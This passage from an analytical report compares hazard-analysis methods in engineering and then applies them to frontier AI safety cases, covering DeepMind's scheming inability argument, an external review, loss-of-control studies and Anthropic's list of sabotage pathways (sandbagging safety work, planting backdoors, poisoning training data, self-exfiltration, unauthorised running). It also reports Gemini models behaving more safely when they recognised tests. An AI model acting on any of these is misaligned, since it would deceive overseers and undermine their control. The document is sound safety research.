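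Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the fraction of everything there was to find that a method found. They instead divided each method's count by the total that the students reported with all three methods. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a requirement once for each method that produced it. Each figure is therefore a method's share of the combined output, and, as with the 94% at CERN, a hazard that everyone overlooked would not have changed it.

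The researchers don't report which requirements only one method produced, or whether an expert would have accepted them. The results rest on only nine lists, three for each method. The scheme for sorting requirements into types came partly from Leveson's book on STPA, and the research group included a developer of STPA software. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA, but it provides little evidence of how many hazards each method leaves out.

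### FMEA and STPA on one braking system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports which hazards only one method found. They studied a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman first analysed it with STPA. Beer, who had 20 years of industrial experience, then did an FMEA from the same description without reading Sulaman's results. Neither had a time limit, and both took about the same time.

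The FMEA produced 21 hazards and the STPA 22. Sulaman matched the two lists, Beer checked the matches, and they arrived at 30 distinct hazards.

| Found by | Hazards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| STPA only | 11 | The car brakes when there is nothing to avoid; the brake controller receives no estimate of the collision risk |
| Both | 11 | The engine keeps driving the car forward during automatic braking |
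| FMEA only | 8 | The brakes fail to switch from automatic to manual; an attacker's device poses as a sensor |

A diagram in the paper gives 9, 13 and 8 instead, because two of the STPA hazards are broad and each match two FMEA hazards. The table here counts each broad hazard once.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods gave similar results. STPA produced more detailed causes, especially delayed or missing signals, because its prompts cover them directly. But it missed some serious hazards. Beer gave the failed switch to manual braking a priority score of 80 out of 125, the joint highest in the FMEA. The false sensor scored 15, the lowest, because Beer rated it very unlikely. That rating is questionable for an attack, since an attacker can choose when to attempt it.

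The results here contradict *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, which says that STPA identifies a superset of the causes that other techniques identify. A better analyst might have found the missing eight with STPA. For example, STPA tells analysts to look for commands that have no effect, such as the failed switch to manual braking. But a better analyst might also have found more with FMEA. With only one person per method, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the person.

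### Comparisons by STPA's developers

Sulaman and colleagues did their study partly because people involved in developing STPA had made the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In one of those comparisons, STPA found all the causes in the fault trees that engineers had used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and some additional ones in the software and the system's design. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses.

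Leveson says in the lecture slides *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* that hundreds of comparisons all show STPA to be better, and that all those that measured effort found it needed "orders of magnitude" less. The studies from Stuttgart and by Sulaman and colleagues, which were already in print, are inconsistent with these claims. The Stuttgart students took longest with STPA, while Sulaman and Beer took about the same time and got similar results.

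Many of the comparisons that favour STPA also have a design weakness, because researchers apply it to a system that another team has already analysed and then count what is new. A second analyst will usually find something new with any method, as Beer's eight extra hazards show. To credit STPA with the additions, the researchers would need to know what a second team would have added with a fault tree.

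Leveson's Black Hawk helicopter example has this problem. The official analysis of the crew's warning system rated the loss of the altitude display in poor visibility as a "marginal" hazard. The STPA described how a crew without a working display, or too busy to notice a slow descent, could fly into the ground. According to Leveson, the STPA also found every cause in the official analysis. A comparison team using FMEA might have corrected the rating too, since FMEA also requires an analyst to work out the effect of each failure.

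### A blind test at a nuclear plant

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body whose members include electricity companies, ran a comparison that avoids some of these problems. As Leveson describes it, everyone received the same design for a nuclear plant's safety system. Independent expert teams applied fault trees, event trees (which work forward from an initial fault), FMEA and HAZOP, while two students spent two weeks on an STPA. After the teams submitted their work, they learned that a plant with that design had suffered a very serious event, a scenario that only the STPA had included.

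*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018) describes the system and the event. It is by John Thomas, who works at MIT and wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. The system controls a steam turbine that drives an emergency water pump for the reactor. No component failed in the event. The turbine's controller received the signal to take over only when a steam valve was already 17% open, and the turbine ran too fast. The STPA had listed letting in more steam when the turbine was already going too fast as an unsafe command. One of the possible causes it listed was a late signal from a switch with the wrong setting.

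The secrecy is a strength because nobody could adjust an analysis to fit the accident. But a single event is a small sample, and this was the kind of accident Leveson designed STPA to find. If a relay had stuck shut instead, the FMEA might have been the analysis that matched. The STPA entry was also one of 14 causes listed under that command, and it could have prevented the accident only if an engineer reading the analysis beforehand had treated it as a reason to change the design.

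EPRI's own staff were more cautious. They told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that analysts had to combine several methods because no single one was sufficient, according to an NRC summary. Their four main methods were event trees, STPA and two kinds of FMEA, one starting from the plant's functions and the other from its components.

In NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), the transcript of a public meeting, EPRI project manager Ray Torok suggested combining top-down analysis with FMEA. An analyst could first work down from the events that matter and then examine only the relevant components, to avoid filling the FMEA with failures that don't affect safety. Torok guessed that this might cut a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages. But if the first analysis wrongly treated a component as irrelevant, that component would get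 no FMEA.

### Tests in use

A stronger test is whether an analysis identifies an accident before it happens. Leveson reports one such case. Two US Navy escort vessels with automatic positioning had run into each other twice during tests. An STPA then found scenarios that were missing from the Navy's fault trees and FMECA. The Navy made no changes, and Leveson quotes the reply that its existing method had worked "just fine" for 40 years. Within two months of entering service, a vessel ran into a submarine in a way the STPA had described.

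This is better evidence than an explanation written after the accident, although it comes from the method's inventor. Its strength also depends on how many scenarios the STPA listed and how specific they were. A match from a list of ten precise scenarios would be much more impressive than one from a list of 300, which could contain a scenario that fits almost any collision.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a Google pilot that applied STPA to the reliability of the company's own services, based on a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Finding the flaws they uncovered sooner "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." If "part-time" meant half of each week, the pilot took about five months of one engineer's work, which is a small expense compared with four major incidents at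 a company of Google's size.

To achieve the estimated saving, Google would have had to find the flaws in time, recognise their importance and fix them, and the Navy's response shows that the last step isn't automatic. The pilot also had no comparison group. Two engineers who spent five months on an FMEA, or on reading old incident reports, might have prevented some of the same incidents. Still, the pilot is good evidence that a systematic search can find serious flaws in software that capable people already maintain.

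### Whether different analysts find the same hazards

Choosing the right method solves only part of the problem if results depend heavily on the analyst, as Carlucci and colleagues accept that theirs do. Around 2000, a European Union project called ASSURANCE had seven experienced teams analyse the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed by several orders of magnitude.

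Those differences in estimated likelihood can also affect which hazards remain on a list. One team might study a burst pipe in detail because it expects one every thousand years, while another might leave it out because it expects one every million years. A regulator who received only the second analysis would see no sign that experts disagreed.

Analysts are also limited by the documents they work from. NRC staff who tried STPA on a reactor design found that the documents were extensive but lacked key information. Sulaman and Beer both worked from a description based on patents and published articles. A patent explains how an invention should work, so it is unlikely to mention a problem such as mud covering a radar. If the description left out such a problem, both lists probably did too.

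The NRC staff also found that a short, intensive period of work was better than a long one for learning to review an STPA, and that meetings gave specialists insights they might not have had alone.

### What analysts missed on the Space Shuttle

Accidents can reveal what an earlier analysis left out. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100, as the physicist Richard Feynman reported after the accident. Around 2010, NASA analysts took their latest risk model, removed the improvements engineers had made to the shuttle over the years, and calculated that the risk on the earliest flights had been roughly 1 in 10.

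The later model included dangers that people had come to understand only by flying the shuttle, such as insulating foam breaking off and striking the heat shield, which destroyed Columbia in 2003. An analyst in 1981 could have used a good method and still underestimated this danger.

The retrospective estimate of a 1 in 10 risk per flight may be somewhat high. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and at that risk the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been only 8% (0.9²⁴). At 1 in 100, it would have been 79%. But even the engineers' estimate was a thousand times the managers', so the managers' error was far larger than any uncertainty in the retrospective estimate.

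Comparing an old analysis with later accidents, such as checking an old HAZOP against a plant's accident records, can only reveal omissions that have since led to accidents. It misses hazards that nobody listed and that haven't yet occurred, so a short or fortunate history makes a plant's HAZOP look more complete than it is.

### A hazard that Boeing had assessed

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a hazard can be listed in advance and still cause a disaster. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft repeatedly activated the software. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

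Boeing had done the required functional hazard assessment, a study of what happens if each function fails or operates when it shouldn't. It included MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, so it rated the hazard less severe than "catastrophic".

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without reproducing the sensor failure that would set off MCAS. The test pilots had to deal with little besides the nose moving down. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Those crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

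Boeing's failure enumeration relied on a success narrative, in which the pilot notices the movement and corrects it. The hospital would make the same mistake if it listed a missed overdose but rated it minor because the pharmacist checks every prescription. A list of hazards is only as reliable as the assumptions behind its ratings, and those assumptions are easy to overlook because nobody records them as hazards.

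STPA, a different method, might have helped. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* recommends it over functional hazard analysis for systems that combine several pieces of software. STPA would have kept the mistaken command on the list whatever the pilots were expected to do, and would have led the analyst to ask why a pilot might not respond. But an analyst confident in the pilots could still have given a weak answer.

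Testing the assumption properly is a more direct remedy. An NRC study involving organisations from five countries compared several methods' predictions about nuclear operators with what real crews did in simulated accidents. Boeing could have tested pilots similarly by feeding the simulator a false sensor reading and letting all the alarms sound. The hospital could insert fake overdose orders on a busy night and count how many the pharmacists catch.

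### Estimating what everyone missed

None of these comparisons shows how many hazards nobody found. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and then count how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, capture-recapture, also works for lists of hazards.

Suppose that two teams study the prescription checker independently. The first finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, so it seems to find about half of the hazards that exist. If its 30 hazards are half of the total, the total is 60. In general,

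estimated total = (first team's count × second team's count) / number in common = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain.

The calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will think of a lost connection, and neither may think of the old weights. Suppose that there are really 100 hazards. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any one of the 50 obvious hazards, but only a 10% chance of finding any one of the 50 obscure ones. On average:

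- Each team finds 45 hazards (40 obvious and 5 obscure).
- The lists have 32.5 in common (32 obvious and 0.5 obscure).
- The estimated total is (45 × 45) / 32.5, or about 62.
- The teams have found 57.5 between them, so they appear to have missed about 5. They have actually missed more than 42.

The estimate is too low because the overlap consists almost entirely of obvious hazards, which makes each team appear to find about 72% of all hazards when it finds 45%. Hazards that neither team could have thought of don't affect the calculation, however many there are. The problem is worse when the teams have the same training or documents, because they tend to miss the same hazards.

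The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the two methods look for different kinds of failure, because their lists will have little in common. The estimate also depends on who decides whether two entries describe the same hazard. In the braking study, the STPA list had 22 hazards and the FMEA list had 19, after merging the FMEA hazards that matched the same STPA hazard. The lists had 11 hazards in common, which gives an estimate of 38, or 8 more than the two analysts found together.

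But in two of the pairs that Sulaman and colleagues counted as different, the hazards look very similar. The first pair is a wrong input from the object detector and a faulty radar or camera. The second is a missing brake signal and a brake controller that fails to activate the brakes. If each pair is one hazard, the overlap rises to 13, the estimated total falls to 32, and the number missed falls from 8 to 4.

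Neither figure accounts for hazards due to human error, because both analysts, by their own classification, found none. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it does rely on the driver to respond to its warning. A driver might mistake the warning for another alarm, or pay less attention to the road because the car can brake by itself.

If two teams that used the same method find only a few of the same hazards, each is probably missing many, and a third team would be worth adding. A large overlap is harder to interpret, since both teams may have listed only the obvious hazards. To find out, the hospital could adapt EPRI's test by giving each team the design of an older checker that had caused harm, withholding the incident report, and seeing whether the team finds what went wrong.

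## What structured searches have found in frontier AI

No catastrophic AI failure has happened, so nobody can check a search for such failures against a real one, as investigators could check Boeing's hazard assessment against two crashes. The evidence comes from small teams that have studied AI companies' published documents and reported the gaps they found. Two of these teams examined the same safety case, which Google DeepMind published in May 2025.

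### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The case concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that their model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm even if it had bad aims, and they did not try to show that its aims were good. Clymer and colleagues call this type of argument an inability argument.

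The argument's first premise is that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. One is "top human-level stealth", meaning that it could avoid its overseers' notice as well as the most skilled people could. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about AI models and how companies deploy and oversee them, can use those facts in its own situation, and looks for more. The second premise is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

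For stealth, the argument is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need equal skill to do the same. For awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the argument and names three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. Phuong and colleagues used five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness.

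An engineer could draw the theory as a fault tree, with severe harm at the top and an AND gate joining stealth and awareness. A model that lacks either ability is then safe, so the developer doesn't have to list everything a scheming model might do. This assumes the tree is complete, meaning that every route to severe harm goes through the gate. The hospital's first tree relied on the same kind of assumption and missed the old weights.

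Phuong and colleagues also listed doubts about their own argument. People might supervise AI systems less closely than they supervise employees, partly to save money. The tests might be too specific to predict behaviour in real use. Few people had taken the stealth tests for comparison, and DeepMind advised readers to take those results "with a pinch of salt". Phuong and colleagues expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months.

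### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports an attempt to find out what an outside team could add. Six reviewers each gave about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, which is close to the 92 working days that the CERN argument took. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to invent, and followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

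The reviewers worked in this order:

1. They read about safety cases and learned the method.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. They examined what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support, and checked its structure and logic.
4. They drew a model of the system that the case seemed to describe.
5. They brainstormed ways in which an AI system inside Google could cause severe harm, and developed four of them.
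6. Some weighed the test results, while others looked for counter-examples and checked the cited literature.
7. They wrote three counter-cases.

The third step was difficult because DeepMind had left important terms open. The top claim in its diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm", with no mention of scheming, whereas the paper's abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Nor was it clear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory.

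### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers then looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused great damage without hiding anything. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate that the UK alone lost $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

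These examples cast doubt on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's reason for requiring exceptional stealth depends on that premise. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike strictly counts, but one counterexample is enough to refute the premise.

Both were accidents, however, and most of DeepMind's paper is about a model that intends harm and has to conceal it. A defender could restrict the claim to scheming, which would make the accidents much weaker evidence against it. But the reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. CrowdStrike is a fair counterexample to that assumption.

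The search that started from harm found the same gap. In three of the reviewers' scenarios, an employee makes a mistake in setting up or supervising an AI system, and the system then causes severe harm. The reviewers judged that stealth and awareness would make these scenarios worse but weren't necessary. In the fault tree, these mistakes are a cut set outside the AND gate, so DeepMind's tests could be perfectly accurate and still not establish its top claim.

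### How much the tests support

The reviewers compared how likely the results would be if a claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false, which is the comparison behind Good's measure. They gave their verdicts in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
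| Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini failed the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence moderately supports claims about what Gemini did in the tests but only weakly supports claims about what it could do in use. One reason is that nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model notices that a setting is preventing it from finishing its task. The reviewers therefore count the eleven as about three distinct tests. If a model with the relevant awareness still failed any one test half the time, it would fail all eleven independent tests only once in 2,048 attempts, but all three once in eight.

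The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative and considered two others weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. One of the latter two measured how often a model could sway a person's decision without being detected, and the models succeeded 35–56% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because persuasion is a different ability from stealth.

The two reviewers who did the weighing said that it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommended it only if time permits. Assurance 2.0's inventors regard such weighing as important, but there is little other practical evidence about it.

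### Three counter-cases

None of the counter-cases argues that Gemini would cause severe harm. Each argues that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

One concern about relying on tests is that a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility without ruling it out. It would be circular for DeepMind to reply that a model without situational awareness wouldn't know it was being tested, because the tests are supposed to show that the model lacks this awareness. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on an AI safety forum, reports that Gemini models sometimes correctly recognised a simulated scenario as a test and typically behaved more safely when they did.

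The same counter-case sets a standard that no AI developer could meet by testing. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion representative uses in a row without a failure. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it applies equally to every frontier model.

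Another counter-case is against relying on human oversight. DeepMind had not said who would review the model's work, how quickly reviewers could step in or who could shut the model down. AI systems can produce more work than people have time to check, and reviewers who see many alerts pay less attention to each. The hospital's pharmacists had the same problem with false flags.

The remaining counter-case is that evidence about a product is not enough without evidence about the company that makes it. A test result may not apply to an updated version of the model, so the company has to control its updates. Somebody must also check that the testing equipment works, and somebody must have the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure. The reviewers point out that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require this kind of evidence.

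All three counter-cases start from parts of DeepMind's argument, so they are unlikely to reveal a danger that the argument never mentions. The reviewers had to look for such dangers in the separate search for routes to harm.

### What the first reading had already found

On their first reading, before the structured work began, the reviewers noticed early versions of many of the concerns they later developed and could see that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. As in a premortem, the reviewers wrote their notes alone and then combined them. They had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so this wasn't a pure test of unaided reading.

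At the end of the project they went back to those notes and found four significant points that six weeks of structured review had not developed:

- The case is about whether the model can scheme, and doesn't consider how inclined it is to do so.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
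- DeepMind calls the case an inability argument, but its reliance on human oversight makes it look like a control argument.

If Gemini is safe partly because people are watching it, the safety case's conclusion doesn't apply where oversight is weaker.

Researchers can also measure, to some extent, how inclined a model is to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the simulation did more to provoke them. Those figures don't show how often a model would misbehave in real use, but they give evidence about inclination that a test of ability would not.

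The structured work added detail that a first reading would probably have missed. Going through the eleven awareness tests showed that most of them repeat one another. Reading the cited papers showed that one of them, which supports DeepMind's point about awareness, also describes failures that require no awareness. The final list has 20 defeaters, but by the reviewers' own labels, DeepMind, which wrote the case, had already noted ten of them.

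No second team read the case without a method or with STPA, so the review can't show how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The review's conclusion that the method succeeded also comes partly from one of its inventors. The reviewers say that if exchanges with DeepMind had been quicker, they could have rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information. If so, a few days of expert reading might have been enough to reach the verdict, and the remaining months went into explaining and documenting it.

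### A research paper or a reason to release a model

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards they would expect of a document that supports a decision to deploy, though they weren't sure DeepMind had intended it as one. The official summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but DeepMind's safety framework described its whole approach to misalignment as exploratory. Criticising the paper for lacking a hazard log, a target for acceptable risk and an estimate of the remaining risk is fair if it helped to justify a release, but would be harsh if it was only research.

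Google's later report, from November 2025, relies on the same theory and tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the level of concern. Google also reported that it had not yet set explicit criteria for accepting risk based on these tests. The argument had therefore become part of an assessment before release, but there was no stated rule for what result would have stopped the release.

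DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. Ten days before the review's date, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this level is assessed more closely, but Google may still accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. The framework thus takes into account a model's inclinations, which the 2025 case left out, but it doesn't fill the other gaps.

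### Three methods applied to a generic AI company

In a June 2026 study, Carlucci and colleagues started from a generic frontier developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code, rather than from a safety argument, as the review of DeepMind's case did. They asked how people could lose control of the agent. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human review and restricted access, and asked which risks would remain.

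They rejected numerical risk models because there is no accepted way to divide loss of control into steps, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Their better reason for setting aside fault trees is that a fault tree needs a definite event at the top, and a gradual loss of control may not have one. They also said that fault trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts, which is too strong, since Vesely and colleagues had already told analysts to ask whether a part could work properly but receive a wrong signal.

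Carlucci and colleagues also set aside FMEA because it focuses on single components and HAZOP because it makes no allowance for an opponent. They instead chose STPA, the related but earlier-stage Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). FRAM is used to find harm that arises from normal variation in people's work. It also assumes, as they acknowledge, that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so their objection to HAZOP applies to FRAM too.

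#### Duties with no named owner

STECA examines a plan for who will control what. AI companies don't publish such a plan, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from safety frameworks, official model reports and legislation. They checked whether each duty had someone responsible for it, a way to carry it out and a source of feedback, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents were fairly detailed about technical restrictions and monitoring, but much vaguer about who sets policy and coordinates the work.

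The documents named no owner for four duties: keeping the access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting on them each quarter, pausing or restricting the system, and reporting incidents. The law requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, so outsiders might reasonably expect to know who produces them. The documents also named someone who could widen the use of a model, but no one who could narrow it.

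These are gaps in what companies publish, and the companies may have filled them internally. Carlucci and colleagues say so, and treat each unanswered question as something a company should disclose. The figure of 50 therefore reflects how little an outsider can verify, not how many unsafe practices AI companies have.

#### Feedback that arrives too late

The STPA covered six kinds of loss and eight hazards. One hazard is that a model's safeguards don't match its actual abilities. One unsafe command that could lead to this hazard is an order to stop the AI agent, given after the agent has produced something harmful. The order might come late because the overseers saw the problem at once but waited for the company's approval procedure, or because a warning sat in a queue. In either case the order has no useful effect, even though everyone does their job and every part works.

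This finding is sensible, but reaching it may not have required STPA. A HAZOP team that applied "late" to the step "overseers stop the agent" would probably have reached it within minutes. Carlucci and colleagues compared their three methods with tests of the model itself, which can't reveal a slow approval procedure. They didn't compare the methods with a HAZOP, a premortem or an experienced manager. Mylius also concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss.

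#### Slow drift

FRAM produced four patterns in which safeguards weaken even though nobody makes an obvious mistake. In one, managers grant exceptions to the rules one at a time, remove alerts that have never found anything, and leave the number of human reviewers unchanged as the agent's output grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them result from the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards weaken together and the company can no longer count on one to catch what another misses.

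In another pattern, a company replaces the model overnight while its monitoring is still set up for the previous one. In a third, the agent's own work accumulates until it makes up much of the material people use to judge whether new work is normal.

A safety case written on the day of release could miss all of these, because every claim in it might be true that day. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report figures such as the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the volume of AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. Companies would publish summaries and give the details to an auditor, to protect security.

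FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They have not confirmed that any company is drifting in these ways. They discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was ordinary software maintenance. Publishing those rejections is useful because readers of a hazard list rarely learn how many ideas the analysts dropped.

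Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the findings depend on the analysts' judgement. A language model proposed many of the scenarios and patterns, which may have influenced what the team considered. They didn't rank their findings, because that would require incident and workload records that only the companies have. Someone inside a company would still have to decide which of the 50 gaps to close first.

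### What alignment researchers' safety cases leave out

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues had already described much of what the reviewers found missing from DeepMind's case. They examined safety cases by researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They found that these cases mainly lacked attention to the system's whole life and a systematic assessment of hazards and risks.

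Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to cover decisions that developers make before they have a finished model to test, such as which weapons-related material to remove from the training data, or whether to use a new design that might make a model's reasoning harder to follow. They object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They also think it odd to borrow the prestige of safety cases from aviation and nuclear power without the methods, since the methods' success was the reason to borrow from those industries.

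Their remedy for the missing risk assessment is a fixed sequence of steps. Developers first identify the hazards and remove those they can. They then make the others less likely or less severe, record the remaining risk, and name a person to decide whether to accept it. For example, a developer can't remove everything relevant to chemical weapons from the training data, but it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The DeepMind case lists doubts but does not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

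Feakins and colleagues also ask when a known flaw becomes a hazard. Developers can give a model a goal that differs slightly from what they want. If a safety case covers only catastrophes, it is unclear whether this flaw counts as a hazard before it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Leveson's approach would avoid this problem because it treats a state that can lead to harm as a hazard, even if that state usually causes none.

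Extinction is harder to fit into their method. Risk assessors usually combine probability with severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. They suggest the British rule of reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But no finite cost is excessive for preventing an infinite harm, so a developer following this rule could never stop reducing the risk unless someone first put a limit on the severity.

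The paper's evidence is a critical reading of other people's work. Its sample safety case uses two hazardous events as examples but doesn't include the search that would have found them. The sample shows where a hazard analysis would fit, but not which additional dangers one would reveal.

### A safety case with a list of its own weaknesses

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes a team's attempt to reuse DeepMind's case. Four people spent twelve weeks playing safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots to work beside people. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to help write the robots' software.

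DeepMind's argument fit RobotCorp poorly because it relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp would not receive with the model. The reviewers' threshold of $1 billion was also a hundred times RobotCorp's limit for financial losses, and RobotCorp would not accept a single death. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the supposed inability argument was arguably a control argument. This was one of the four early points that the external review had left undeveloped, and it turned out to be a main reason a customer couldn't use the case.

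The team wrote a new safety case and paired it with a "negative account", a table of 18 defeaters. The table lists which part of the case each defeater threatens, how serious it is and whether it has been resolved. Four concern RobotCorp's controls, eleven concern the argument inherited from DeepMind, and three concern the case as a whole. Seventeen were still unresolved. The table therefore shows that the inherited argument is the weakest part, which would be hard to tell from the positive case alone.

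One defeater concerns the top claim, that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The team allotted half of this risk to deliberate misuse by people and a quarter each to honest mistakes and scheming. These parts sum to the total, but nobody had derived the total or shown the system could meet it. The figures are targets, like the "budgeted" ones in Kelly's fault tree for aircraft brakes.

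Because of these doubts, the team limited the agent to product development, added physical limits on the robots that software could not override, and decided to fund more work instead of deploying. It also planned to delete the inherited argument. This is encouraging, because a search for failures is useful only if someone acts on the results. But RobotCorp had no deadline, customers or revenue to lose, so its chief executive could change course more easily than the chief executive of a real company.

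The team then compared its case with British government guidance on insider risk, meaning harm by a company's own staff, and found several gaps. The case contained little about the theft of commercial secrets, and it omitted the possibility that an AI agent might have a bad influence on employees or help an outsider. The closest entry in its table of 18 defeaters is a general concern that using the agent might change how employees behave. The case also contained little about motivation, which the guidance lists as a precondition of harmful behaviour, along with capability and opportunity.

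Some of these omissions were deliberate, since the team had left misuse to a separate safety case. Even so, a list from another field included dangers that the team had not raised when looking for weaknesses in its own argument. The defeaters all targeted claims already in the argument, while the guidance was based on the behaviour of human employees and written by people who had never seen the case.

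The studies from 2026 agree on a good deal, including the need for a hazard analysis and for a clear description of who oversees the AI system, but they are not independent. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the external review and the RobotCorp study, and two of the other reviewers, Sean Fillingham and James Walpole, also worked on the study of a generic AI company. Feakins and colleagues are a separate group, but they come from the same engineering tradition as Bloomfield. People trained to expect a hazard log will notice when one is missing, but they may all overlook a danger that their tradition's methods don't cover.

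## What AI developers and regulators now ask for

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted a search for hazards alongside the argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already does something close to this in its published risk reports, where it names routes by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe and then argues that each carries little risk. DeepMind, OpenAI, the European Union and several American states ask for other mixtures of argument and search, and most let the company choose how to search.

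### Anthropic's lists of pathways

Anthropic tried the format in 2025 in a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests frontier models, reviewed the drafts. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered nine pathways:

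1. The model quietly makes less than its full effort across safety research.
2. It sabotages particular safety projects.
3. It plants back doors in code for later misaligned models to use.
4. It poisons the training data of later models.
5. It leaks information to damage its developer.
6. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
7. It keeps running inside the company without authorisation.
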